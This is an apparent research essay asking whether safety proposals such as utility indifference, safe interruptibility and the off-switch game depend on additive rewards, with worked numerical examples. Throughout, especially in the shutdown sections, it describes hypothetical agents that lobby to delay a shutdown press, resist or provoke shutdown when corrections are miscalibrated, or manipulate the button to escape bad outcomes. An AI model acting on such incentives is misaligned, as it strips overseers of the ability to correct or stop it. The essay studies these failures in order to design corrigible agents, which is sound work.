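If the coin toss happens in the second period, M is (½√10)² = 2.5, and the plan is worth ½ × 5 + ½ × 2.5 = 3.75. If it happens at the start, the person learns at once that the plan is worth either 7.5 or 2.5. The certainty equivalent of that gamble is (½√7.5 + ½√2.5)², or about 4.67, so the person prefers to know early, even though they can't use the information.

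Habit and worst-moment preferences still fit a utility over histories, but this preference does not. Both coin tosses give the history (5, 10) half the time and (5, 0) the other half, so any u(h) gives them the same expected value. The von Neumann–Morgenstern framework treats them as a single lottery. We could distinguish them by including the moment of learning in the history. Lu and colleagues mention patients who would rather hear about a fatal disease later, and a month of dread is part of what happens to someone. A utility over these fuller histories can rank the two tosses, but it then depends on what the person knows as well as what they consume.

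Evidence that people have such preferences is mixed. Lu and colleagues reanalysed the decisions of Harold Zuercher, a manager who decided each month whether to replace the engines of a fleet of buses. A model with Epstein–Zin preferences fitted his decisions significantly better than an additive one, and the estimates suggested that he preferred uncertainty to resolve late. Under the Epstein–Zin model, he would find a certain payment of $120 a month as good as the uncertain revenue from a bus, compared with $61.60 under the additive model. However, the study covers only one manager, and a more flexible model can also fit better by compensating for mistakes elsewhere in the analysis.

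Finance researchers usually assume the opposite, that people prefer uncertainty to be resolved early, and sometimes that they prefer this very strongly. Meissner and Pfeiffer (2017) cite a calculation that people in one standard model would give up 31 per cent of their lifetime consumption to have all uncertainty resolved early, a figure they call debatable. Rohde and Yu told half their students the outcomes at the end of the session and let the others find out as the payments arrived. They found no effect of this timing on the students' attitudes to the link between payments.

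### Changing your mind is a different problem

*Hyperbolic discounting* is probably the best-known departure from Samuelson's formula, but it is still additive. A hyperbolic discounter weights a reward t days away by 1/(1 + kt). With k = 0.25, a reward of 10 today beats 12 tomorrow, which is worth only 9.6. When the first reward is 30 days away, the two are worth 1.18 and 1.37, so the person plans to wait for the 12 but takes the 10 when the day comes. On any given day, the person values each plan as a weighted sum and passes the separability test. The person's choice changes because the relative weights change as the rewards get closer.

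Habit causes the reverse problem, in which preferences aren't additive but the agent still carries out its plans. An agent's past consumption can reverse its choice between two plans. The agent hasn't changed its mind, because if asked in advance about each possible past, it would have preferred the same plan that it later chooses. Haskell makes dynamic consistency an axiom of a framework that also covers habit. Epstein–Zin preferences are dynamically consistent too. A person can have both problems, like a smoker who is addicted and keeps putting off quitting.

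Switching from waiting for a reward to taking it is not always a change of mind. *Why wait?* (2026) gives the example of a reward that grows by a fixed amount per unit of time, with a constant discount rate of 5 per cent. The best time to collect it is after 20 units, so someone who waits until then and collects it has followed the original plan throughout.

Researchers have started to measure the time preferences of language models, but mostly with questions that can't detect a failure of separability. *Utility Engineering* (2025) offered models $1,000 now or a different sum up to five years later and found that a hyperbolic curve closely fitted GPT-4o's choices. Rios-Sialer, Darveshi and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model*, found that the models they tested discounted three to eight times less steeply than people, but that this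 patience was unstable across contexts. *Sparks of Rationality* (2026) found that most models' choices didn't vary with delay and reward in the expected way. Each option in these tests is a single payment on a single date, so the tests can't show whether what happens in one period affects preferences about another. Abdel Haq, Chandra and colleagues (2026), in *Revealing Life Preferences Through LLMs*, came closer to testing this by asking GPT-5.4 and a sample of Americans to choose between whole life stories. GPT-5.4 predicted a person's choice better than another person's choice did. The stories varied income, length of life, health and hardship at work, but the study didn't test whether the order of good and bad years matters. Giving models the museum visitors' choices about five Saturdays would be a better test and easy to run.

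### Mistakes, or part of what people value?

An AI system that serves people shouldn't copy every pattern in their choices. The students' choice in the cold-water experiment is the one most likely to be a mistake. They chose from memory, and a system that followed their choice would give them 30 more seconds of pain with no benefit. The colonoscopy patients did benefit if a better memory brought them back for a test they needed. Kahneman, Wakker and Sarin (1997), in *Back to Bentham?*, defend the sum as the right standard for judging such episodes. They add up the quality of experience moment by moment, assuming that each moment's score already includes any effect of earlier moments.

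The restaurant answers are harder to dismiss this way. The museum visitors had both plans in front of them and weren't relying on memory. The Harvard students' wish to save the best for last grew stronger when the question described the whole sequence, whereas we would expect it to weaken if it came from overlooking something. Habit isn't obviously a mistake either. If rich food makes plain food less enjoyable, a system that ignores this will be wrong about how much people enjoy their meals.

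Philosophers have argued that the shape of a life matters apart from how it feels. Velleman's *Well-Being and Time* (1991) compares two lives whose good and bad periods add up to the same amount: one starts badly and improves, and the other starts well and declines. Most people think the improving life is better. That alone doesn't refute additivity, because a sum that gives later years more weight would also rank the improving life higher.

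Velleman's example of two marriages is more of a challenge. It compares two lives, each with ten unhappy years of marriage followed by happy ones. In one, the person divorces and finds happiness in a new marriage. In the other, the couple work through their problems, and their happiness grows out of what they learned. Velleman thinks the second life can be better because the bad years weren't wasted, even if the two lives are equally happy in every year. Changing the weights on the years can't capture this, since the same weights would give both lives the same total.

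Broome's *Weighing Lives* (2004) raises a related problem for judging the world one moment at a time. In one case, a single person lives for 80 years. In another, two people live for 40 years each, one after the other. If all the years are equally good, every moment looks the same in both cases, with one person alive and doing well. A method that values each moment separately and then combines the results can't count the longer life as better. Broome therefore combines the value within each life before comparing across people.

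A defender of the sum can reply that the repaired marriage seems better only because we imagine the couple taking satisfaction in what they have overcome. If so, their later years are happier, and an ordinary sum already counts the difference. This reply has some force, since it is hard to imagine two such lives feeling exactly the same. But anyone who still prefers the repaired marriage after assuming the years are equally happy needs another way to defend the sum. They could give the later years a higher value because the couple earned their happiness, but then the value of those years depends on what happened before them.

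## Does recording the past in the state remove the problem?

There is a simple way to turn any utility over histories into a sum of rewards. At each step, the designer pays the agent the amount by which that step changes the utility of the history so far. If h is the history up to now and t is the next step, the reward is

r(t; h) = u(h·t) − u(h)

When we add these rewards over a whole history, the intermediate terms cancel, leaving the utility of the finished history minus a constant, the utility of the empty history. The expected sum therefore ranks all lotteries over histories as u does. Bowling and colleagues point out that this makes the reward hypothesis trivially true for any preferences that satisfy the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms. But this does not show that a safety proof about agents that maximise sums covers every agent with a utility over histories.

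### A sum for the worst moment

Take the passenger who judges a drive by its most dangerous second. Suppose each of three stretches of road has a safety score from 0 to 10. The utility of the drive so far is its lowest score, starting from 10 before the car moves. Here is a drive with scores of 6, 3 and 8:

| Stretch | Score | Lowest score so far | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 6 | 6 − 10 = −4 |
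| 2 | 3 | 3 | 3 − 6 = −3 |
| 3 | 8 | 3 | 3 − 3 = 0 |

The rewards add up to −7, which is the lowest score minus 10. A drive that scores 5 on every stretch earns −5, 0 and 0, a total of −5, so the agent prefers it, as the passenger does. Adding up the scores themselves would favour the first drive, by 17 to 15.

If the same three scores come in the order 3, 6, 8, the rewards are −7, 0 and 0. The stretch that scores 6 had a reward of −4 when it came first, but it has a reward of 0 after the 3. These rewards depend on the past, so they are not Markov. The passenger's preferences haven't changed, so they still fail the separability test.

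The formula also assumes no discounting. With γ = 0.9, the designer would have to multiply the reward at step 50 by about 175 to cancel the discount.

### What the rewriting costs

Bowling and colleagues don't treat this reward as settling the hypothesis, because the agent can't in general compute it from its latest observation. Computing it requires a complete memory of the history, which a bounded agent or observer may not have.

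The usual remedy is *state augmentation*, which adds a record of the past to the state so that the reward becomes Markov. Recording the entire history always works, but it makes the number of possible states enormous. Even if each step can go only two ways, a thirty-step task has more than a billion histories, and dynamic programming has to calculate a value for each.

Recording the whole history in the state also makes learning harder. A simple reinforcement learner estimates how good a state is by returning to it many times and averaging what follows. If the state is the whole history, it never recurs within an episode, and in a long task it rarely recurs in later ones. A soda-can robot that ran its battery flat in the morning would have learned nothing about searching on low charge in the afternoon, because its longer history would put it in a new state. A neural network can generalise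 between similar histories, but the designer then relies on it to treat the right ones as similar.

The division of utility into steps can also be arbitrary. If the passenger ranks only finished drives, that ranking doesn't determine the utility of an unfinished one. The designer could set it to 0 and give the full utility as reward on arrival, so the first drive's rewards would be 0, 0 and 3 instead of −4, −3 and 0. Both versions rank finished drives identically. A single step's reward therefore no longer measures how good that step was, which is why the rewriting doesn't remove the problem for proposals that use myopic agents.

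The most serious problem is that "the agent maximises a sum of rewards" no longer rules out any behaviour. Suppose a robot only spins on the spot. Let u(h) be 1 if the robot has spun at every step of h, and 0 otherwise. Spinning then earns a reward of 0 and the first departure from it earns −1, so the robot maximises its sum of rewards. The same construction works for any fixed rule of behaviour, including one that resists shutdown, so no theorem can derive safe behaviour from this assumption alone. A proof also needs some restriction on the rewards, usually that they are Markov on a particular set of states, and the rewriting gives up that restriction.

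### How much memory does a preference need?

Most preferences don't need the whole history. Haskell derives the smallest sufficient record by merging histories whenever the difference between them can't matter. Two histories merge if they meet three conditions:

- They end in the same physical state.
- The agent values every plan for the future equally after either of them.
- They would still merge if the same further step followed both.

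The last condition lets the agent update its record from the old record and the new step, without consulting the history again. Haskell proves that any other record that supports the same step-by-step evaluation must distinguish all the histories that this one distinguishes. An agent that plans with the record alone also does as well as one that uses the full history.

One of Haskell's examples is a habit stock z, a running average of past consumption. After the agent consumes c, the stock becomes αz + (1 − α)c, and the utility of consumption in each period depends on c − z. Suppose α = 0.5 and the stock starts at 4. Consuming 2 and then 6 takes the stock to 3 and then 4.5. Consuming 6 and then 4 takes it to 5 and then 4.5. Because the stock ends at the same level, the agent has the same preferences from then on and doesn't need to remember which history happened.

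For the worst-moment preference, the state only has to record the lowest score so far. Haskell's axioms exclude this preference because one of them requires extra consumption to be worth something when the value of the future stays the same, and a score above the minimum adds nothing. But the result about planning doesn't use that axiom, so it still applies once the designer records the running minimum in the state.

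For twenty steps with whole-number scores from 0 to 10, the records compare as follows:

| Preference | What the agent must record | Possible values |
|---|---|---|
| Habit, if only the last period sets the standard | The last period's consumption | 11 |
| Worst moment | The lowest score so far | 11 |
| Threshold of 10 | The total so far, counting anything above 10 as 10 | 11 |
| Curved total | The total so far | 201 |
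| No restriction | The whole history | About 7 × 10²⁰ |

A single number can record an entire history. If consumption is always 0 or 1 and α = 0.5, every history of a given length leaves a different habit stock, because the past choices act like the digits of a binary fraction. The stock is still a convenient record because nearby stocks lead to nearly the same preferences, so the agent can round it to two decimal places with little loss.

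Rounding doesn't help when even small differences in the past change which action is right. For example, a guide who must lead a group back by exactly the route they took out has to remember every turn. With two paths at each of 20 junctions, there are 1,048,576 possible routes to record, and each extra junction doubles that number. No two of these records can be merged, because each route requires a different return journey.

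Haskell's results apply only to tasks with a fixed final period, and only when the agent's options depend on nothing beyond its current state and record. If a budget depends on past spending that doesn't affect the preferences, the record must include that spending too. The construction also requires the preferences to be known already. An AI system that has to infer what people want can't derive the right record in advance, and it may misread their behaviour if its record leaves out something like a habit.

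### Learning with a memory

Researchers have developed several ways for agents to learn when rewards depend on the past. A *reward machine*, which Toro Icarte and colleagues introduced in 2018, tracks progress through a task with a finite set of states. It moves between states when certain events occur and gives a reward for each move. In an example from *Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Reward Machines* (2025), an agent that reaches a marketplace receives a reward of 1 if it has collected gold and 1.1 if it has collected platinum, as long as it has followed the right order and avoided the traps. The machine needs a different state for each metal. The agent chooses its actions based on both its surroundings and the machine's state, and the reward is Markov given both.

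Either a person has to specify the machine or the agent has to learn it. *RM-VLM* (2026) builds reward machines from plain-language task descriptions. *Fully Learnable Neural Reward Machines* (2025) replaces definite states with probabilities so that a neural network can learn the machine. A finite machine still can't solve the guide's problem if there is no limit on the route's length. *Pushdown Reward Machines for Reinforcement Learning* (2025) adds a stack, a memory that returns the most recent item first. That suits the guide, who must undo the last turn first, but the stack still has to hold the whole route.

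In *Policy Gradient Methods for Non-Markovian Reinforcement Learning*, Kar, Chandak and colleagues (2026) let the agent learn what to remember. At each step, the agent updates its memory using the old memory, its last action and the new observation, then chooses an action based only on the updated memory. After each episode, the algorithm adjusts the probabilities of the memory updates and actions according to the rewards that followed them. Some earlier methods trained the memory to predict future observations, which can require remembering details that don't affect the reward. Kar and colleagues' method outperformed two of these on a range of tasks where observations or rewards depend on history.

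They also prove that the learning converges to a point where small changes to the memory or the policy no longer help. This doesn't guarantee that the policy is the best one, or that the memory keeps everything the goal depends on. A memory large enough to store every history would lose nothing, but the aim is to use a much smaller one.

### What happens when an agent forgets

An agent with path-dependent preferences can abandon its own plans if its memory leaves out something those preferences depend on. Take the habit agent from earlier, with α = 0.5 and a square-root utility. It now chooses whether to consume 2 or 4 in period 1, and then chooses between (2, 6) and (4, 4) for the next two periods. The total utilities are:

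| Period 1 | Followed by (2, 6) | Followed by (4, 4) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4.65 | 4.56 |
| 4 | 4.24 | 4.83 |

At the start, the best plan is to consume 4 in every period. But if the agent's state doesn't include past consumption, in period 2 it ranks the remaining options as though it had consumed nothing. It then switches to (2, 6) and ends up with 4.24, the worst outcome in the table. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dynamic Choice* (2007) describes the general problem, in which each choice in a series seems to serve the agent's concerns but the series as a whole serves them badly.

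Strotz (1956), in *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization*, set out the main ways to respond to such a conflict. The conflict Strotz studied arises because the discount rate changes with distance from the present, as in hyperbolic discounting. With a constant rate, plans stay consistent even if each period's utility depends on past consumption, so the inconsistency in our example comes from forgetting the past rather than from habit itself.

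A planner who doesn't foresee the conflict will keep making plans and dropping them. Strotz calls this person a spendthrift, and later writers say *naive*. In the example, the naive agent gets 4.24.

Someone who does foresee it can *precommit* by removing the later options or attaching a penalty to them. Strotz took his nine-month academic salary in twelve monthly payments, even though he earned less interest that way. A forgetful agent that precommits to (4, 4) gets 4.83, minus whatever it loses by precommitting.

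If the planner can't precommit, it can choose the best plan among those it will actually follow, which Strotz calls consistent planning and later writers call *sophisticated* choice. The forgetful agent will pick (2, 6) whatever it does first, so it should consume 2 in period 1 and get a utility of 4.65. Binding itself is therefore worth up to 0.18 units of utility. This incentive matters for safety because an AI system that commits itself to a plan may also be harder for its operators to redirect.

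Machina (1989), in *Dynamic Consistency and Non-expected Utility Models of Choice under Uncertainty*, argues that agents shouldn't ignore the past. Critics had said that people whose preferences violate the independence axiom would abandon their plans, and could therefore lose out by their own standards. Machina replied that this follows only if they disregard everything that might have happened but didn't, and people with non-separable preferences have no reason to do that. A risk they have already run is over, but like a meal they have already eaten, it can still affect what they want next.

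In Machina's example, a mother has one treat and two children. She doesn't mind which child gets it, but she would rather toss a coin than choose. Her daughter wins the toss, and her son then asks for another, since their mother has said she prefers tossing to choosing. If only the future counted, she would have to agree after every toss and would never hand over the treat. She can refuse because he has already had a fair chance. Her preferences violate independence if the outcomes are just "daughter gets it" and "son gets it", but a utility function over histories can represent them if the history includes the toss.

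Researchers still disagree somewhat about what consistency requires. Hill (2020), in *Dynamic consistency and ambiguity*, argues that the usual formal condition is wrong, because the contingencies that matter are those the decision-maker had in mind when planning.

Edward McClennen (1990) defended another option, *resolute choice*, in which an agent carries out a plan because it adopted the plan, even if it would prefer something else on reconsidering the options. A resolute version of our forgetful agent consumes 4 and then sticks to (4, 4). It gets the full 4.83 without giving anything up to bind itself. It is hard to explain why, in period 2, the agent should act against its current ranking. McClennen answers that agents who can do this fare better overall. An agent of Machina's kind never faces the conflict, because its ranking in period 2 already takes the first period into account.

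Both approaches require memory. Machina's agent has to remember the relevant part of its past, while McClennen's has to remember its plan. If chance events can intervene, a complete plan needs an instruction for every situation that might arise, so storing it can take as much memory as storing the history.

### A test for safety proposals

The rest of the analysis tests each proposal by replacing the sum of rewards with an arbitrary utility over histories, u(h), and checking whether the definition still makes sense, the guarantee still holds, and the computation is still feasible.

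The definition requires more than the existence of some history-dependent reward. An instruction to stop work once today's reward reaches 5 depends on how the designer divides the utility between days, which u(h) may not determine. But an instruction to maximise expected utility without entering a certain room makes sense for any u(h).

If a guarantee's proof cancels past rewards from both sides of a comparison, the proof fails for a general u(h). The guarantee might still hold for other reasons, though a counterexample would rule that out. If the designer adds a record of the past to the state, the proof has to work on the enlarged state, and any condition it places on states has to remain plausible for the enlarged state.

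Recording the past in the state can make planning harder to compute, depending on the preference. Recording a running minimum adds very little computation, but recording the guide's route can make exact planning impossible in practice, even when the proposal is well defined and its proof is sound.

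## Does indifference to a shutdown button require additive rewards?

An agent that maximises almost any utility function has a reason to stop people from switching it off, because it can usually achieve more by continuing to run. *Utility indifference* removes this reason by compensating the agent for whatever it would lose. If the compensation is exactly right, the agent gains nothing by preventing or causing a shutdown. The method doesn't need a utility that adds up over time, but one of its most detailed versions uses a discounted sum, and the compensation is wrong if a designer applies that version unchanged to other preferences.

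### Compensating an agent for shutdown

Armstrong (2010), in *Utility indifference*, imagines a person with a detonator guarding an AI. The AI has a reason to seize the detonator before misbehaving, unless it values worlds where the explosives go off as highly as worlds where they don't. Armstrong starts with a utility for each possible world and a chance event that decides whether the explosives go off. For each history leading up to that event, the method calculates the average utility of the worlds with an explosion and of those without one, then adds the difference to the utility of each world with an explosion. The method doesn't require additive rewards, because it never divides a world into periods.

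*Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015) puts the idea into a three-step model. The agent takes an action a₁, observes o, which shows whether its programmers have pressed a shutdown button, and then takes action a₂. Its utility U(a₁, o, a₂) is a single number for the whole sequence. U is built from two utility functions that the programmers supply, U_N for normal operation and U_S, which favours shutting down safely.

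The obvious approach, using U_N if nobody presses the button and U_S if somebody does, usually gives the agent a reason to influence the choice. Suppose continuing is worth 10 on average and shutting down is worth 4. A press then lowers the agent's expected utility by 6, so it will give up some utility to prevent one. If the programmers raise the value of shutting down to 15, the agent will want them to press the button and might do something harmful to provoke them. A value of exactly 10 would make the agent indifferent, but only until its prospects change. If it won a lottery, continuing would be worth more than 10, and it would again want to prevent a press.

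Soares and colleagues therefore add a correction to U_S that depends on the first action:

f(a₁) = E[U_N | no press; a₁] − E[U_S | press; a₁]

In the example, f is 10 − 4 = 6. If some other first action raised the value of continuing to 50, f would be 46.

After a press, f is the same for every a₂, so it doesn't affect the agent's choice, and the agent shuts down because that maximizes U_S. Before a press, the agent expects the same utility v whether or not the press comes. If the probability of a press is p, the agent's expected utility is pv + (1 − p)v = v, so it has no reason to give up anything to change p.

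The only sum in this argument is over possible outcomes, not over time, so neither the definition nor the guarantee needs additive rewards. The argument would be the same if U_N depended on habits, on the worst moment or on whether a threshold was reached.

### Corrections for whole histories

Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *'Indifference' methods for managing agent rewards*, also avoid the assumption. What they call a reward function gives one number to each full history, so it is what we have been calling a utility over histories. They mention that a sum of per-step rewards is a special case, and that some of their methods need the more general form. One method makes the agent's goal depend on whether some event happened:

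R(h) = I(h)R₁(h) + (1 − I(h))R₀(h)

Here I(h) is the probability that the event happened in history h. In general, products like these don't split into one amount per step.

The running example is a robot at a concert venue. At the door, it is meant to give wristbands to customers old enough to drink, and later it serves drinks at the bar. It loses 1 if it asks for identification, or if a person checks a customer and finds that the robot decided wrongly. It gains 1 for each drink it serves to someone with a wristband. People check only 1 per cent of customers, so the robot does best by giving everyone a wristband. It then averages 0.99 per customer, compared with about 0.50 if it gives wristbands only to customers who look old enough.

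To prevent this, Armstrong and O'Rourke treat the move from the door to the bar as a change of goal from R to R′. Just after the change, the robot receives a correction:

C = V*(R, h) − V(R′, h)

V*(R, h) is the expected value under R of the whole history, if the robot had kept doing its best for R. V(R′, h) is the expected value under R′ of the history the robot now expects. Subtracting the second term cancels any gain the robot would have made at the bar from its extra wristbands, so it goes back to judging customers by how old they look. Armstrong and O'Rourke prove that an agent with this correction acts optimally for R before the change and for R′ after it.

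The short note *Indifference utility functions* says that its author first defined indifference through reward signals and called the utility version "more complicated". The complication is slight. The correction compares button presses that change the agent's utility function with presses that fail to change it, so the formula requires the button to have a small chance of failing.

### Holtman's discounted sum

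Holtman (2020), in *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation*, does assume a sum. Holtman observes that Soares and colleagues' utility function takes the entire history as its input, and replaces it with the more common model, in which utility is a discounted sum of rewards. In the step when people press the button, the agent receives a correction of

f = V(R_N) − V(R_S)

where R_N and R_S are the reward functions for before and after the press. V(R) is the discounted sum of future rewards that an agent pursuing R would expect from that point on.

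Holtman tests the correction in a simulated car factory that runs for 25 steps. In each step, the agent can build ten petrol cars or ten electric ones. A petrol car is worth 2 before the button is pressed and −2 after, while an electric car is always worth 1. The public will press the button after step 6 unless the agent interferes, which it can do by building nine petrol cars instead of ten and using the spare capacity to lobby for an earlier or later press.

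Without the correction, the agent lobbies to delay the button press whenever it has any power to do so. Each lobbying action means making one fewer petrol car, while each step of delay lets the agent earn 20 instead of 10. If its lobbying power is high enough, the public never presses the button. With the correction, the agent doesn't lobby at any of the power levels Holtman tried, and the public presses the button after step 6.

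Holtman's discount factor is 0.9, and 19 steps remain when the button is pressed. Building petrol cars under the old rewards would have been worth about 173, and building electric cars under the new ones is worth about 86. The correction of about 86 makes up the difference, so the agent gains nothing by delaying the press.

Holtman also tried changing the reward for electric cars after the button press. At exactly 2, the agent stopped lobbying, but at 1.5 it lobbied for a later press and at 2.5 for an earlier one. A designer would have to find the right number before switching the agent on. Holtman credits Armstrong's *Motivated Value Selection for Artificial Agents* (2015) with the insight that the agent can calculate the balance itself when the press comes. Holtman's second paper, *AGI Agent Safety by Iteratively Improving the Utility Function* (2020), extends the correction to any change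 of reward function that people make through an input terminal. Hudson's corrigibility transformation is a later, related method.

Holtman's proof uses the fact that rewards add up in two ways. It compares only future rewards, because past rewards add the same amount to every option's value. It also assumes that a correction added to the reward at one step raises the total value by that amount, regardless of what happens before or after. Neither assumption holds if value is a nonlinear function of the summed rewards.

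Even so, the proof covers more than additive preferences. Holtman requires every world state to contain a complete record of the states before it, which is state augmentation in its fullest form. For a factory with a fixed lifetime, a designer can therefore take any utility over histories and reward the agent at each step with the change in utility, as we did for the worst-moment preference. With no discounting, Holtman's theorem then applies. The correction is wrong only if the designer calculates it from one set of rewards and the agent cares about something other than their sum.

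### A correction in the wrong units

Suppose an agent will earn either 20 or 0, with equal chances, if it continues to run, and 4 if it enters shutdown mode. Continuing is worth 10 on average, so the additive correction is 6. An agent that maximises expected total reward is then indifferent, since it expects 10 either way.

Now suppose the agent's utility is the square root of its total reward. If it has earned nothing so far, a press gives it 4 + 6 = 10 for certain, which is worth √10 = 3.16. Continuing is worth ½√20 + ½√0 = 2.24. The agent wants its operators to switch it off and would give up as much as 5 units of reward to make that happen. If it has already earned 100, a press is worth √110 and continuing is worth ½√120 + ½√100. The gap is only about 0.01, because the square root curve is nearly straight between 100 and 120.

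| Earned so far | Utility of continuing | Utility of a press with a bonus of 6 | Reward bonus that would balance them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.24 | 3.16 | 1.00 |
| 100 | 10.48 | 10.49 | 5.77 |

The error can also make an agent resist shutdown. Suppose its goal is to reach a total of 15. If it has earned nothing, continuing gives it a 50 per cent chance of success, but a press leaves it with 10 and certain failure, so it will try to prevent one. If it has earned 5, continuing still succeeds half the time, but a press with the same correction brings its total to 15, so the agent prefers a press.

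Adding a bonus to the total can also change how the agent behaves after the press, which the correction was supposed to leave unchanged. Suppose shutdown mode offers a careful procedure worth 4 and a quick one worth either 0 or 10, with equal chances. With no bonus and nothing earned so far, the square-root agent chooses the careful procedure, which it values at √4 = 2, over the quick one, which it values at ½√0 + ½√10 = 1.58. But the quick procedure has the higher average reward, 5, so the additive correction is 10 − 5 = 5. With 5 already in its total, the agent values the careful procedure at √9 = 3 and the quick one at ½√5 + ½√15 = 3.05, so it chooses the riskier, quick procedure.

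### What a correct version costs

To fix this, the designer can calculate the correction in units of utility and add it outside the curve. In the original example, if the agent has earned nothing, the correction is 2.24 − √4 = 0.24. If it has earned 100, the correction is 10.48 − √104 = 0.28. In each case, the agent expects the same utility with or without a press. Since the correction is no longer part of the total reward, it can't affect the agent's attitude to risk, and an agent offered the two shutdown procedures chooses the careful one. Soares and colleagues already use this correction, as do Armstrong and O'Rourke.

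Holtman admits that a plain sum of rewards ignores risk. If a bet would either quadruple car production or reduce it to nothing, Holtman's agent takes it when the chance of winning is 25.0001 per cent, though most people wouldn't. Holtman says that an agent that dislikes unpredictable results could also be proved corrigible, but doesn't give the proof. If a curved utility function represents that dislike, rewarding the agent with changes in utility seems to provide a proof.

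The drawback is that the correction now depends on the past. If utility is a curved function of total reward, the agent has to know how much reward it has already earned. If utility can be any function of the history, every partial history can need its own correction, as Soares and colleagues point out in a footnote.

The exponential curve is an exception, because past rewards only rescale its utilities. With a utility of 1 − e^(−x) for a total of x, the gamble between 20 and 0 is as good as a sure 0.69. The balancing bonus is 0.69 − 4 = −3.31, however much the agent has already earned. This memorylessness is enough to keep past rewards out of the correction, even when preferences aren't additive.

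The amount of computation required is also a weaker objection to indifference than it seems. Soares and colleagues prove that, before anyone presses the button, their agent acts exactly like one that maximises U_N and believes nobody will press it. The agent can therefore plan that way without working out a correction for every history. Planning for a complicated U_N may take a great deal of computation, but that would be true even without a shutdown button.

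Indifference has other failures that are unrelated to additivity. Soares and colleagues' agent won't give up even a tiny amount of utility to make sure that machines it builds also obey shutdown commands, because the correction makes up for any loss in the shutdown case. It may also use the button to avoid bad outcomes. In one example, it gets 10 if a coin lands heads and nothing if it lands tails. It can raise its expected utility from 5 to 10 by building an arm that presses the button on tails, because the correction depends only on the cases where the button isn't pressed. Holtman's correction removes the incentive to take bad bets this way, but his agent neglects equipment it would need only after a press, so he adds a separate penalty for letting such equipment fail. Soares and colleagues suggest that a solution may have to abandon utility maximisation, and Thornley's proposal moves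 in that direction by giving the agent no preference between some trajectories.

### Interrupting an agent while it learns

A learning agent can learn to avoid interruptions without reasoning about the button. *Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) describes a warehouse robot that earns a reward of 0.6 for sorting boxes indoors and 1 for carrying boxes in from outside. It rains half the time, and when it does, a person shuts the robot down and carries it indoors, so it earns nothing. The robot may learn to stay inside, although its designers want it to fetch the boxes.

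Whether it does depends on its learning rule. *Q-learning* and *Sarsa* are two standard methods that estimate the return from each action in each state. After an action earns r and leads to state s′, they move the estimate towards these targets:

- Q-learning: r + γ × (the estimated value of the best action in s′)
- Sarsa: r + γ × (the estimated value of the action the agent actually takes in s′)

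If an operator forces the agent's next action, Sarsa includes that action in its estimate, so the agent learns to avoid places where people interrupt it. An agent using Q-learning doesn't learn this, because Q-learning always bases its estimate on the best next action, even when the operator forces a different one.

In another of Orseau and Armstrong's examples, with γ = 0.5, an agent can stay in one place and receive a reward of 0.9 per step, for a discounted total of 1.8. It can also take a route that gives 1 per step, for a total of 2, but passes through a place where an interruption makes it lose that step's reward. If interruptions happen there at least half the time, the route's total falls below 1.75. Sarsa then learns to stay, while Q-learning still learns to take the route. Updating Sarsa's estimates with an action the agent would have chosen itself can fix this.

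Orseau and Armstrong call an agent *safely interruptible* if its choices approach those that would be best if no further interruptions happened, even as interruptions become almost certain to take effect. This definition relies on per-step rewards more than utility indifference does. It measures the value of the future anew at each step, giving the next reward full weight, so later choices can matter as much as earlier ones. A general utility function over histories has no per-step rewards to reweight in this way. If the first hundred steps settle nearly all of an agent's utility, its later choices barely affect it, and the agent will meet the definition in the long run however badly it chooses.

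Adding a record of the past to the state can restore the guarantee for Q-learning, but only if the number of states stays finite and the agent can still reach each state from any other, as the proof assumes. A record of the whole history violates this assumption because the agent can never return to an earlier state. A count that resets every morning avoids this problem.

Suppose a robot has to fetch a fixed number of boxes each day and gets no credit for falling short. It has five hours left and needs five more boxes. Each hour, it can work carefully and fetch one box, or rush, which brings in two boxes 40 per cent of the time and none otherwise. If nobody interrupts it, working carefully guarantees success. If someone stops it for an hour, it needs five boxes in four hours, so it has to rush at some point, and its chance of success falls to about 50 per cent. A robot that earns 1 per box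 would work carefully in both cases, because rushing brings in only 0.8 boxes an hour on average.

The robot with the quota can still count as safely interruptible. Orseau and Armstrong's definition compares an agent with the best policy from the same point in the same history, and here the best policy is to rush. They recognise that interruptions give an agent a different history and that some agents may behave badly as a result. Under a quota, unlike under additive Markov rewards, lost time can give the robot a reason to rush, so an operator who stops it for safety may make it more dangerous for the rest of the day.

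Q-learning has a further problem if the robot's state leaves out the number of boxes it has fetched. Interruptions would then affect what the robot learns, even though Q-learning ignores forced actions. The value it learns for rushing at three o'clock would depend on how often it is behind schedule by then, which depends on how often people have interrupted it.

Orseau and Armstrong also prove a weaker result for an idealised agent that can learn any deterministic environment a computer could simulate. This agent uses its whole history and doesn't need states to recur, but the proof relies on discounting to ensure that rewards far enough in the future make almost no difference. For the proof to work with another kind of utility over histories, that utility would need a similar property.

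### The off-switch game

The off-switch game, which Dylan Hadfield-Menell, Anca Dragan, Pieter Abbeel and Stuart Russell published in 2017, gives a robot a different reason to accept shutdown. The robot tries to satisfy a person's preferences but is uncertain what they are. It can act at once, switch itself off, or wait and let the person decide whether to switch it off.

Suppose the robot's planned action is worth either 6 or −4 to the person, with equal chances, and only the person knows which. Acting at once is worth 1 on average, and switching off is worth 0. If the robot waits, the person will allow the action when it is worth 6 and prevent it when it is worth −4, so waiting is worth 3. In general, if U is the value of the action and the person always chooses correctly,

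E[max(U, 0)] ≥ max(E[U], 0)

so waiting is never worse than the other options. The robot makes a single decision, and U can be the value of everything that follows from it, so the question of additivity doesn't arise.

The assumption that rewards are additive can arise if the game is repeated. The argument still works if the person judges each action by how it would change the value of the whole history, but it can fail if they judge each action on its own. For example, the goal might again be to reach a total of 10, with a choice between a sure 1 and a coin toss for 5. A person who compares only the average rewards will always let the robot toss the coin, even when the total is 9 and the sure 1 would meet the goal.

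The robot also needs to be uncertain about the right things. Soares and colleagues object that uncertainty about a goal doesn't protect against mistakes in how the agent resolves that uncertainty. Their example is an agent whose programmers tell it to maximise people's inner satisfaction. It might be unsure whether opiates or stimulants work better and try to find out, but it would still resist anyone who tried to stop it from drugging people.

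## Do shutdown proposals that rank whole trajectories avoid the assumption?

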